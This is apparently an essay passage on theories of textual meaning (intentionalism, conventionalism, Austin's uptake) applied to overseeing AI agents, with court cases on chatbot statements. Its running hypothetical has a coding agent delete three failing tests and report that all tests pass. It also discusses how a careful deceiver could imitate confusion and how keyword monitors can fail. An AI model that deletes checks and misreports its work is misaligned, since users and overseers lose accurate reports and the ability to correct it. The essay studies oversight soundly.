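Farrell thinks they should have treated literature the same way. He distinguishes an author's communicative intention, the intention to say a certain thing, from the artistic intention to achieve something by saying it. A joke can fail because nobody understands it, or because people understand it but don't laugh. Farrell argues that readers have to understand what an author is saying before they can judge whether it works, and that they come to understand it by working out what the author meant.

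Beardsley reached the opposite conclusion and dropped the special treatment of practical messages. He distinguished what a speaker means from what a sentence means, and held that a sentence's meaning depends on "public conventions of usage" in a whole community. In one of his examples, a sculptor says that a twisted piece of polished teak symbolizes Human Destiny. If the sculptor's word were enough, someone else could copy the piece, call it "Spirit of Palm Beach, 1938", and be equally right.

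In *Authors, Intentions and Literary Meaning*, Irvin (2006) describes conventionalism as the general theory that conventions of language fix a work's meaning, perhaps with some background knowledge about the places and events it mentions. What the author meant by the words plays no part. Irvin compares writing to pole vaulting, where a vaulter's intention to clear the bar, however obvious, doesn't get the vaulter over it.

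Hirsch objected that conventions allow too many meanings. He claimed that "My car ran out of gas" could mean that a Pullman railway carriage dashed out of a cloud of argon. Irvin answers that conventions usually make one meaning the default, and only an unusual context displaces it. For a user who supplied the tests, the default meaning of "all tests pass" is that those tests pass. If a sentence remains ambiguous, a conventionalist can say so. Irvin asks why an author should be able to remove an ambiguity merely by having meant one thing, when a competent author would rewrite the sentence. An overseer can likewise send an ambiguous summary back and ask for a list of the tests that ran.

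It is harder to decide whose conventions count. Irvin imagines readers in Oklahoma City and Wichita who understand the same words differently. Programmers and their customers may likewise differ over what "all tests pass" means. The natural solution is to use the conventions of the person an agent's summary was written for. The meaning then depends slightly on the agent's intention, because it depends on whom the agent was addressing, but the task record normally shows that.

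Conventionalism also cannot easily account for authors who use a word in their own way and leave enough clues for readers to follow. Irvin considers this a serious fault in a theory of literature, where readers often enjoy such usage. The fault matters less for a status report, where a private vocabulary is usually a defect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes a more basic criticism. Beardsley's examples show that a sentence can mean something its author didn't intend, but not that the intention counts for nothing. Speakers belong to the community whose usage makes the conventions, so what each of them means has some weight. The entry compares that weight, in most cases, to a microgram against a boulder, and concludes that readers should ignore speakers' intentions in everyday discourse. That seems right for the agent's summary, because one agent's private sense of "all"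 can't change what the word means to a user.

### A rule for overseers

Under this view, overseers would judge an output or action by its public meaning, its context and the effects a competent person would foresee, and would disregard the stated intent. Foreseeable effects are an addition to conventionalism, needed because an action such as deleting a file has no dictionary meaning. The closest Wimsatt and Beardsley come to this addition is their demand that a machine should work. Some laws already disregard intent, such as those that hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product whatever the manufacturer intended.

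In the case of the deleted tests, the overseer would judge the summary and the deletion separately, without considering what the agent believed. The user will take "all tests pass" to include the three that failed, so the summary is misleading and the agent has to correct it. If the program still uses the function that the tests checked, deleting them foreseeably lets faults go undetected, and the overseer restores the tests. If the new feature replaced that function, the deletion does no harm and can stand, but the summary still has to mention it.

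When an overseer judges what an agent did without relying on its stated intent, the agent cannot improve its verdict by writing a better excuse, and two agents that do the same thing in the same circumstances get the same verdict. The overseer can still read the chain of thought for clues about where to look, which is the advisory role that Wimsatt allowed authors in 1968.

### The same words doing different things

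Critics of conventionalism often cite irony, because an ironic sentence uses the same words as a sincere one. Many of Defoe's first readers took *The Shortest-Way with the Dissenters* as a sincere attack on the Dissenters. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation*, Hirsch used the pamphlet to argue that only the author's intention can make a text ironic. Beardsley replied that irony must be possible for readers to understand. Irvin adds that conventions can mark a sentence as ironic in a particular context. If an agent writes "another flawless build" under a page of error messages, the context makes the irony clear. But if it reports that all tests pass and later says it was being ironic, the excuse fails under the rule, as it should.

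Some recent conventionalists deal with irony differently. According to Harris in *Intentionalism versus The New Conventionalism*, Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone argued in 2015 that much more of communication is conventional than people had thought, and that the rest prompts open-ended imagination rather than really communicating. Stainton and Viger (2018), in *two questions about interpretive effects*, report that Lepore and Stone put irony, sarcasm, humour and hints in this second group. An overseer would still need to consider hints, because an agent might never state that the code is safe, but mention only reassuring facts and leave the user to draw the conclusion. The rule can deal with this only because it covers foreseeable effects as well as meaning.

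Quotation is one of the easier cases to judge without relying on the model's stated intent. A model summarizing a harassment complaint may have to reproduce the words "I know where you live", which would be a threat in a message to the victim. The quotation marks, the attribution and the recipient show the difference, and an overseer can see all three.

In his account of fiction, Beardsley borrowed the idea of an illocutionary act, which is what someone does in saying something, such as accusing, promising or warning. When Wordsworth calls on Milton, who had been dead for more than a century, to come back and help England, Beardsley thinks the poem represents an appeal without making one. Similarly, a model that writes a villain's threatening letter for a novel represents a threat but threatens nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions whether literary form always has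 this effect. It argues that Alexander Pope seems simply to be giving his own views in verse in the *Essay on Man*. This matters for oversight because a fictional chemist who explains in accurate detail how to make a nerve agent also explains it to the reader. An overseer can accept that the scene is fiction and still block it because of what readers could do with it.

The rule is hardest to apply to dual-use requests, which serve harmless and harmful purposes equally well. Suppose a user asks for a script that finds every computer on a network with a certain security flaw. An administrator would use it to repair the machines and an intruder to break into them. The user's intention is what matters here, and the request and the answer may be identical in both cases. The overseer can look at more of the context, such as whether the user controls the network. A bare statement such as "I'm the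 administrator" helps little, because an intruder would say the same. If the context doesn't reveal the user's intention, the overseer has to judge the script by its likely effects across everyone who might ask for it. The administrator and the intruder then get the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them.

### Confused or deceptive

The most serious objection is that a rule which ignores intent cannot distinguish a confused model from a deceptive one. Wimsatt and Beardsley's murder example, which they used against Coomaraswamy, supports this objection to their own view. Courts distinguish murder from accidental killing largely by what the killer intended, and could not do so from the death alone. Similarly, an overseer who considers only the three missing tests cannot tell whether the model was confused or deceptive.

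The overseer can restore the tests and have the summary corrected without knowing which it is, but this doesn't help someone deciding whether to keep using the agent.

Another reply is that judging a work and studying its author are separate inquiries, and anti-intentionalists object only to confusing them. Wimsatt and Beardsley call literary biography "a legitimate and attractive study in itself". Beardsley also accepted that a work is indirect evidence of what its author intended, as a son's height is evidence of his father's. So an overseer can reject the summary on public grounds, then investigate the agent separately. This answers the objection, but anyone who gives this reply must admit that the rule covers only part of the overseer's job.

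The investigation can rely on what an agent does instead of what it says it intended. An agent that deletes tests out of confusion should stop once someone explains their purpose, while one that is hiding faults may continue. This method still infers intent from behaviour, so it supports distrusting stated intent but doesn't show that intent is irrelevant. It can also fail against a careful deceiver, which could stop after the explanation to make its earlier deletions look like confusion.

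## The case for letting the audience decide

A user who reads "all tests pass" cannot see what the agent intended, so they work out what it seems to be telling them and act on that. Some philosophers think a text's meaning is a well-placed reader's best conclusion about what the author meant, even if the author meant something else. J. L. Austin argued that some speech acts, such as warning somebody, need a hearer who recognizes them. Courts have also begun to judge chatbots' statements by how a reasonable person would take them.

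### The best supposition about the author

Hypothetical intentionalism is the view that a text means what a well-informed audience would be most justified in thinking its author intended. William Tolhurst proposed it in "On What a Text Is and How It Means" (1979), and Jerrold Levinson developed it in a 1992 essay. Both agree with Hirsch that readers look for an author's intention, but they hold that the readers' best-supported hypothesis about that intention determines the meaning, whether or not it is true.

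Irvin illustrates the difference with William Carlos Williams's short poem "This Is Just to Say", in which the speaker admits to eating some plums. Suppose Williams, by mistake or out of stubbornness, had meant peaches. Nothing else in the poem would reveal this. If his actual intention fixed the meaning, the poem would be about peaches and no reader could find out. Under hypothetical intentionalism, the poem is about plums even though Williams meant peaches, because readers have no reason to suppose anything else.

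Tolhurst asks what members of the author's intended audience would be most justified in thinking the author meant, given what they know from belonging to that audience. Levinson preferred an appropriate audience, since an author might have a very odd one in mind. Appropriate readers know the language, the period, what kind of work they are reading and what else the author has written.

The appropriate readers can be hard to identify. Gomringer had used *avenidas* in a 1955 manifesto to illustrate what he called a constellation, a few words placed together like a group of stars. Someone who knew the manifesto would be unlikely to think the poem carried a message about women. But the Berlin university trains social workers, and Grüttemeier reports that the students' representative read the poem "from a social worker's perspective". Hypothetical intentionalism doesn't settle whether the right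 audience for a poem on that wall is people who know concrete poetry or people who walk past it every day.

According to Irvin, the theory restricts which evidence the audience may use. It allows the conventions of the language, general background knowledge, the author's other works and the public facts of the author's life. The audience may also consider what the author has publicly said about the work, but shouldn't treat a statement of intention as decisive. It should generally ignore private journals, because a private note cannot fix the meaning of a public work. Levinson makes one exception to the rule that the author's actual intentions don't count. In his view, they usually determine what kind of work it is, such as a satire or a poem, and therefore which conventions readers should apply.

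The coding agent's chain of thought resembles a private journal, since the user normally never sees it. If "obsolete" appears only there, it cannot change what the summary told the user. If the agent had put the word in the summary, it would count as evidence, though not as proof. The agent's earlier reports to the same user count too. If the agent had explained in a dozen of them that "all tests" means whatever tests remain in the project, this user would have good reason to understand the new summary in that narrower sense, though another user would not. A strict conventionalist finds such private usage hard to explain.

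If two hypotheses about a poem have equal support, Levinson also allows readers to choose the one that makes it a better poem. Overseers should not adopt this part of the theory, because it would mean giving an agent the more flattering of two equally likely interpretations.

Noël Carroll, the modest intentionalist, objects that people usually care about a hypothesis because it might be true. If readers want to know what the author intended, it seems arbitrary to forbid them to read the author's journal. A supposed intention that differs from the real one also played no part in producing the text, so it cannot explain why the text is as it is. Levinson's defence is that literature is public and its meaning should be open to any careful reader. Carroll is not persuaded, because he thinks literature is more like conversation.

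Carroll's objection is right about explaining the agent's conduct. An overseer who wants to know why the agent deleted the tests should use the whole record. But the objection isn't right about what the agent told the user, because what the user was entitled to believe depends on what the user could see.

### An author made up for the purpose

In another version of the theory, which Irvin associates with Alexander Nehamas, readers imagine a postulated author instead of asking about the real one. This author resembles the real one but has full command of the language and knows everything the text could mean. As far as possible, readers explain each feature of the text by this author's purposes rather than by accident. Prufrock's mermaids could then allude to Donne even if Eliot had never read the line, provided the allusion made good sense of the poem.

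*Texts Without Authors* argues that letting the audience decide what a text means is the best theory for literature written by AI. It starts from the claim that language models work by recognizing patterns and have no intentions about the text they produce. The person who writes the prompt isn't the author either, because that person doesn't write the words or know beforehand what they will be. But some of these texts still seem to mean something.

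The paper compares them to rocks that the wind has arranged to spell a verse of Shakespeare. Left alone, the rocks only look like a text. If an artist photographs them and presents the result as "Shakespeare Rocks", they become an Artificial Text, which has no author but has a curator who invites people to read it. The paper also counts *ReRites*, a collection of AI-generated poetry that David Jhave Johnston arranged and edited, as an Artificial Text. It then applies six theories to such texts.

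| Theory | What fixes the meaning | Verdict for texts written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme actual intentionalism | The author's intention alone | Rejected: there is no author |
| Modest actual intentionalism, no fallback | The author's intention, if the words allow it | Rejected: the text would be meaningless |
| Modest actual intentionalism, convention as fallback | The author's intention if the words allow it, otherwise convention | Rejected: it turns into conventionalism |
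| Hypothetical intentionalism, actual author | The best hypothesis about the real author | Rejected: there is no author |
| Conventionalism | Public rules of language and context | Workable, but misses some meanings |
| Hypothetical intentionalism, postulated author | The best hypothesis about an ideal author | Preferred |

The paper offers two books as examples of what conventionalism misses. Caroline Bergvall's *Via: 48 Dante Variations* prints the opening canto of Dante's *Inferno* in Italian, followed by 47 English translations. The work is clearly about translation, though none of its lines says so. Stephen Marche's *Death of an Author* is a detective novella about a murder involving an AI company. Marche wrote it almost entirely with ChatGPT and similar models, and it is partly about how it was made. The paper argues that rules of language give the meaning of the sentences, but that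 readers find the larger meanings only by supposing that an author put the sentences together for a reason.

These examples don't fit the argument well. Bergvall put the translations together for a reason, and Marche decided to make a novella about AI with AI. The meanings belong to the arrangement, and a person made each arrangement, so an ordinary intentionalist can explain them without postulating an author. The paper accepts that the photographer is the author of "Shakespeare Rocks" as a photograph, and by the same reasoning Bergvall is the author of *Via* as a compilation. To show that readers need a postulated author, the paper would need a text with a larger meaning that nobody had arranged.

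The choice between the last two theories may also matter less than the paper suggests. A conventionalist could say that readers have conventions for whole works as well as for sentences, and that by convention, 47 translations placed side by side invite comparison. Irvin thinks the postulated author may be equivalent to a sophisticated conventionalism like this, though she doesn't see that as a fault.

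The rejection of the other four theories depends on the claim that models have no intentions. The paper doesn't argue for this claim but relies on work by John Searle and Ned Block from 1980 and 1981, long before large language models existed. If models do have intentions, the four theories become viable again.

The paper gives a good reason to think that a text can be misread even if it has no author. Nobody can correctly read *Animal Farm* as an allegory of the 2016 American election, which took place decades after Orwell wrote it. A postulated author limits the possible readings in the same way, which distinguishes the paper's view from Barthes's. So an overseer who doubts that models intend anything can still call a user's reading of a summary correct or incorrect. But the paper is about literary meaning, which it distinguishes from the literal meaning of sentences, and a status report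 has little meaning beyond the literal. The paper also doesn't settle how to tell which AI-written texts have a fixed meaning.

The postulated author would be dangerous if an overseer used it to explain the deletion. The record shows that the agent removed three failing tests, ran the rest and reported success. Because the postulated author is fully competent and does nothing by accident, it would have known how this looked, and the overseer would read the record as a cover-up. But a confused agent would have left the same record. Critics do little harm when they credit a poet with a lucky accident, but an overseer who reasoned the same way would mistake ordinary errors for sabotage.

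### Warnings that nobody recognizes

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin separated three things that happen when someone speaks. The *locutionary act* is saying something with a certain meaning. The *illocutionary act*, which Beardsley borrowed for his account of fiction, is what the speaker does in saying it, such as warning or promising. The *perlocutionary act* is what the speaker brings about by saying it, such as frightening or persuading someone. "There is a bull in the field" might be a warning to walkers or just a description of the scenery. If it is a warning, it may also persuade them to take another path.

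Austin calls the hearer's recognition of the illocutionary act *uptake*. He argues that a speaker has not warned an audience unless it hears the words and takes them as a warning. A promise, too, normally requires that someone heard it and understood it as a promise. This makes sense because a warning gives people the chance to protect themselves, and a promise gives somebody something to rely on. Neither can happen if the words go unheard or the hearer takes them for small talk.

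Uptake is different from the effects that follow it. Walkers who understand the warning but enter the field anyway have still been warned, even though they weren't persuaded. A walker who mistakes the shout for a greeting, but turns back because it has started to rain, stays safe without any uptake.

Austin thought hearers could be wrong about what a speaker had committed to. If someone says "I might look at that tomorrow" and a colleague takes it as a promise, the colleague has misunderstood. But he also thought speakers could not get out of a commitment by appealing to their private intentions. He mentions Euripides' Hippolytus, who says that his tongue swore an oath but his heart did not. For Austin, a promise made with no intention of keeping it is still a promise, given in bad faith. If a user tells the coding agent not to touch the tests and it agrees, it has accepted a commitment,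 whatever its chain of thought contains.

P. F. Strawson suggested in 1964 that Austin had asked for too much, and that a speech act normally requires only that the speaker aim to secure uptake. Grice's account of speaker meaning similarly requires the speaker to intend recognition but doesn't require the hearer to provide it. Strawson's version seems fairer to someone who shouts a warning at a stranger wearing headphones, but Austin's is more useful for safety because a warning doesn't protect anyone if nobody recognizes it.

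Suppose the agent recorded, somewhere in a log of several hundred lines, that it had removed three test files. A user who reads only the summary won't know this, so on Austin's account the agent hasn't warned them. If the summary had opened with "I deleted three failing tests that I think are obsolete, so please check them", the user would have recognized a warning, and the agent would have given one even if the user ignored it. An overseer can require this by making the agent get the user's confirmation before it deletes a test. Clicking to confirm doesn't prove that the user understood, but it is better evidence of uptake than a line in a log.

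### Courts and the reasonable reader

Courts have had to decide cases about chatbots' statements without settling whether a chatbot can mean anything. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the customer's understanding was what mattered. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund.

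To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless in making it, that he had reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. None of these elements concerns what the chatbot meant. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, which in effect made the chatbot responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found it reasonable to rely on the chatbot, because customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. He awarded Moffatt $812.02, including interest and fees.

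The correct page was one click away. Similarly, anyone who opens the list of changed files can see that the agent deleted the tests. But Rivers did not think customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and by the same reasoning, a user shouldn't have to check the agent's summary against its file changes.

*Walters v. OpenAI* went the other way in May 2025. ChatGPT had told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT had made up the accusation, and Walters sued for defamation in Georgia. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the test under Georgia law is whether a statement could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts" about the person. According to the order, quoted at length in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*,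 Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction and had seen repeated disclaimers, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact without trying to verify it. Riehl disproved the claim within about an hour and a half and, as the ABA Journal reports, never published it.

Walters had anticipated the point about disclaimers. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes his brief, which compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" before each story. This is a good argument, since a general warning that a tool makes mistakes cannot mean that nothing it produces states a fact when people use it to learn facts. Walters also lost because he could show neither fault by OpenAI nor any damage, and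 Goldman thinks a case this weak offers only limited guidance.

Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, describes the judgment's perspective as that of a "reasonable AI user". Tedone expects disclaimers may count for less as people come to trust AI more. The same sentence under the same disclaimer might then convey a fact to a later reader that it didn't convey to Riehl. A hypothetical intentionalist can accept this because, on this view, meaning depends partly on what the audience knows and expects.

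Two rulings from 2026 have limited how far *Walters* helps AI companies. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the activist Robert Starbuck sued in Delaware Superior Court over 22 false statements by Google's AI tools, including invented accusations of sexual assault. Google relied on *Walters*, but the court refused to dismiss the case. In the opinion, available on the Delaware Courts website, the judge considered two tests that Google said the Georgia court had applied: whether a reasonable reader could have believed the statement, and whether the actual recipient did. Delaware law doesn't include the second test, since it requires only that a third party would understand the statement as defamatory. The first test depends on how people came to read the statement, and the Georgia court had ruled on that only after both sides had gathered evidence. The judge also declined to consider the disclaimers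 until there was evidence of which users had seen them.

Starbuck also relied on a chatbot's account of itself. He alleged that Google's AI generated text admitting to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked, and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he was asking the court to disbelieve the AI's statements about him but believe its statements about itself. The judge let both admissions stand only because the claims in a Delaware complaint need to be possible, not probable, so their reliability is a matter for later in the case.

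In May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop associating two publishers with scams and subscription traps in the AI summaries above its search results. It held Google responsible for the AI-generated text, although Google had argued that it was only displaying other people's information. ASIS International reports that the court also found that a notice telling users to check the information was not enough, and that Google plans to appeal.

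None of these courts needed a theory of what the AI meant, but an audience test may not be enough when a court wants to punish someone. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, including one telling her to die. Colorado's courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. Justice Elena Kagan agreed in the majority opinion that whether a message is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it. But the Court held that, to convict, the state must also prove the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence.

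*Counterman* therefore judges what the words meant by how the audience would understand them, but makes punishment depend on the speaker's state of mind. The state-of-mind requirement protects free speech, because people who fear prosecution for an innocent remark may say less than the law allows. That concern doesn't apply to a coding agent, but an overseer has another reason to separate the two questions, since treating a confused agent as a deceiver leads to the wrong fix. The overseer can have a summary corrected because it misleads the user. Before treating the agent as deceptive, the overseer should look for evidence that the agent had some sign the user would be misled and went ahead anyway.

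### The user, the reviewer and the monitor

At least three audiences might read the agent's work, and they don't see the same things.

| Audience | What it usually sees | What it would best suppose "all tests pass" to mean |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The summary | The tests that existed when the work began pass |
| A trained reviewer | The summary, the changed files and the test log | The tests that the agent ran pass |
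| An automated monitor | Whatever its operators supply, perhaps including the chain of thought | Either, depending on its instructions and what it sees |

Tolhurst would choose the user, because the agent wrote the summary for the user. Levinson's appropriate audience is harder to identify, but for this summary it should be a competent user with the information a user normally has. A trained reviewer is more careful and better informed, but understands the summary correctly only because they have seen the deletion it leaves out. If that knowledge counted, the agent could mislead every user and still have told the truth, as long as an expert could find the missing tests.

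The reviewer is a better audience for the record as a whole. Someone who knows how such agents usually behave can judge whether the deletion looks like routine tidying. The chain of thought has no intended audience, so Tolhurst's test doesn't apply to it, and the reviewer can only treat it as evidence.

An automated monitor is the least suitable judge of what the summary means, partly because a model's own reasoning can persuade it. Using one also raises a problem about uptake. Suppose the agent writes in its chain of thought that the deleted tests might have caught a real fault. A keyword monitor may flag the line and save it to a file that nobody opens. Austin would say that no one has received a warning. If the monitor stops the work or passes the line to a person, the note has served the purpose of a warning, whether or not a program can recognize anything in the way a person does.

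### Readers whom fluency misleads

The main objection to all these views is that audiences are bad at interpreting machines. People learn to infer intentions by dealing with other people, and a person who gives a fluent and considerate explanation usually understands the matter. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned users' remarks back into questions, and was troubled when people confided in it as if it understood them. Models now write far better than ELIZA did. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

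Such mistakes can be expensive. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI summary that falsely claimed the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River alleges that customers cancelled contracts as a result, and it seeks more than $100 million. If the audience decides what an agent meant, an agent with a pleasant, confident style could get a more favorable interpretation than its conduct deserves. A user might read "I carefully reviewed the test suite and removed obsolete cases" and assume that a careful review took place.

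Hypothetical intentionalists can reply that they mean the guesses of a careful, well-informed audience, not those of actual readers. Such an audience would know that a model can describe a review it never carried out, so it would give the word "carefully" little weight and look for signs that the agent had opened the test files. The reasonable reader in *Walters* was an idealized reader of this kind and wasn't misled.

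The reply works, but it can excuse too much. A sufficiently suspicious reader will never take a model's report as stating a fact, so no report can mislead that reader. OpenAI's disclaimers had this problem. Users have to be able to rely on an agent's summary, so the ideal user should know that models make mistakes without assuming that this one has.

It is also unclear what a fully informed audience would know. A critic can learn how Wordsworth tended to think about nature, but nobody yet knows as much about how a model's phrases relate to what produced its behaviour, so we cannot assume that an ideal reader would know it. Whether "obsolete" supports a charitable supposition depends on how often such words are true when models write them, which experiments would have to measure.

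Idealizing the audience further also makes the view less distinctive. If its members have a perfect command of the language but know nothing special about the author, they will reach the conventionalist's conclusions. If they have all the evidence about the author, including private evidence, they will look for the actual intention, as Hirsch did. Hypothetical intentionalism differs from both only when the audience has some of the evidence about the author but not all of it. A partly informed audience suits the question of what the agent told its user. But a careful deceiver can arrange what such an audience sees, so an overseer who suspects deception needs evidence the audience doesn't have.

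## Whether a language model has intentions, and whose intentions would count

If the author's intention settles what "all tests pass" means, the author must have intended something. An intentionalist who decides that language models have no intentions therefore seems unable to interpret the summary. A conventionalist does not need to decide whether models have intentions, because the rules of English and the setting give the sentence a meaning whoever or whatever wrote it. A hypothetical intentionalist who accepts a postulated author in place of the real one does not need to decide either.

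### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept the consequence for intentionalism. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions.
2. Language models do not have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use ambiguous sentences to defend the need for intentions. In their example, Sita sees something in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the flying animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sporting equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, "bat" meant the animal she had in mind, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently.

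They then extend the point to all words. The same sounds and marks could belong to countless languages, so something has to connect a speaker's words to the conventions of one language. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. They agree that Humpty Dumpty was wrong, because conventions limit what a speaker can intend. They also don't require the speaker to plan consciously. Sita's intention can be implicit, consisting only in the fact that her thought about an animal explains why she spoke.

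Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even implicit intentions of this kind. A model breaks text into tokens, which often don't match whole words, turns them into lists of numbers called vectors, and learns to predict the next token. If it has any beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to follow which. When Sita gives someone directions to New York University, she remembers a train and a station, whereas the model has only patterns of tokens to draw on. It also chooses tokens partly at random, so it can give inconsistent answers to the same question.

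Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue partly from the claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to equipment. This is true when the word enters the network. But Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that current models then replace each word's vector with one that depends on the surrounding text, so the two uses of "bat" get different vectors. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a vector can distinguish two uses of a word without being about bats, and that part of their argument is harder to answer.

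Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why the outputs seem meaningful by comparing them to a trail in the sand. If an ant happened to trace out Sita's sentence, a passer-by would read it automatically, in effect pretending that a competent speaker had written it. They call the result *ersatz meaning*. Mallory (2023) similarly argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that the outputs are literally meaningless but have a meaning within a fiction. Ersatz meaning can still be useful. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that a bat can, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because that reading answers the question and is more likely to teach them something true.

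Choosing the reading most likely to be true would serve an overseer badly. "All tests pass" is true if it covers only the remaining tests, so the overseer would read it that way and miss the problem. The method suits text that is probably accurate, but an overseer is trying to find out whether the text is accurate.

If the argument is sound, the word "obsolete" in the agent's chain of thought is neither honest nor a lie. It could still be evidence for an overseer if it tended to accompany one kind of deletion more than another, just as a mechanic can learn from an engine's noise without thinking the engine means anything by it.

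### Meaning without a speaker's intention

Grindrod grants for the sake of argument that models have no communicative intentions, but argues that their words could still have meaning. A language exists before any particular speaker uses it. People may have needed intentions to set up its conventions, but a later user might follow those conventions without having such intentions each time. Grindrod uses theories by the philosophers Gareth Evans and Ruth Millikan to show how this could work.

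Evans thought that each name has a *naming practice*, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Producers of the practice deal with the thing directly and can add information about it. Consumers rely on information from others when they use the name, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. They can talk about Aristotle for the same reason we can, but they depend on people for their entire connection to the world. A coding agent fits this description less well than a chatbot, since it opens the test files and runs them itself.

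On Millikan's theory, people go on using a word or a type of sentence because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. Statements survive, for example, because they often give hearers true beliefs. A particular use of a word has its meaning if this history helps to explain why the word appeared there, whatever the speaker had in mind. Grindrod argues that the history does help to explain a model's output, because training makes the model sensitive to the reasons people had for using a word in one place and not another. It doesn't explain the ant's trail, which is a coincidence, and a program that chose each word by looking only at the previous one would be too crude to qualify.

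Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against views of this kind by imagining a language, English\*, with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. They conclude that the model can't be responding to meaning. Someone who follows Millikan could reply that the two models, though identical, would be using different words, because the words have different histories. It is also doubtful that people could mean wildly different things and still produce texts with the same statistics, since what people write depends partly on what they are writing about.

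Ambiguity is a more serious problem for Grindrod. Evans himself thought a speaker had to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, because many people share names. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that later conversation might settle what a word referred to, but concedes that explaining words such as "that" will take much more work. On this suggestion, a list of completed tests in the agent's next message might settle what "all" covered, but the user could already have released the program by then.

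Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots' outputs are meaningful, outputs are meaningful only if communicative intentions lie behind them, and chatbots have no communicative intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the outputs are meaningful. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever accept that they are, and credit ChatGPT with beliefs, desires and intentions, as "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". Stone and Stojnić think meaning doesn't require communicative intentions, even for what people say.

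In one of Stone and Stojnić's examples, a doctor means to remind a child about a test at school, but accidentally sends the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse. The nurse tests a patient at four. The doctor never intended to give that instruction, but the nurse can fairly claim to have followed it. Similarly, a speaker who means to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" by a slip of the tongue, and so use the word "bat" unintentionally. Stone and Stojnić think the word someone utters depends on which entry their mental vocabulary supplied, and on that entry's history in the language. This also lets them explain Sita's case without appealing to her intention, because her mental vocabulary supplied the word for the animal.

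Their best reason for treating the outputs as meaningful comes from a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays it had not opened and, when she grew suspicious, replied "I am actually reading them". Anyone who calls that reply false accepts that it means something, and so does an overseer who calls the AI agent's summary false or misleading.

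But Stone and Stojnić set aside whether a chatbot itself means anything by its words. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) distinguish *semantic intent*, which requires that words come from an internal representation of their meaning, from *pragmatic intent*, which concerns what a system might achieve by producing them. They credit models with semantic intent because they think much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, as "postage stamp" is related to payment, letters and delivery. They also think models probably do some implicit planning. An overseer deciding what to do about the agent mainly needs to know about its pragmatic intent, which a theory of what its sentences mean won't provide.

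### Intentions as the best explanation

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett developed interpretationism, a view of intention that does not depend on how a system works inside. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) summarize it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. Suppose an overseer assumes an agent wants a clean result, and so correctly predicts that it will delete failing tests, leave passing ones alone and switch off other checks that get in its way. On this view, if nothing else explains its behaviour as well, the agent wants a clean result.

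Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of token prediction would not refute this. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. In a passage quoted in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014), he argues that they would still miss "something perfectly objective", the patterns that can be seen only by thinking in terms of beliefs and aims. Lederman and Mahowald find such a pattern in how models use new names. A model can make up a name for something and keep using it for that thing, although nobody used the name that way in its training text. They think intentions explain this more easily than the details of the network do, so the pattern should make anyone with some confidence in interpretationism more confident that models have intentions.

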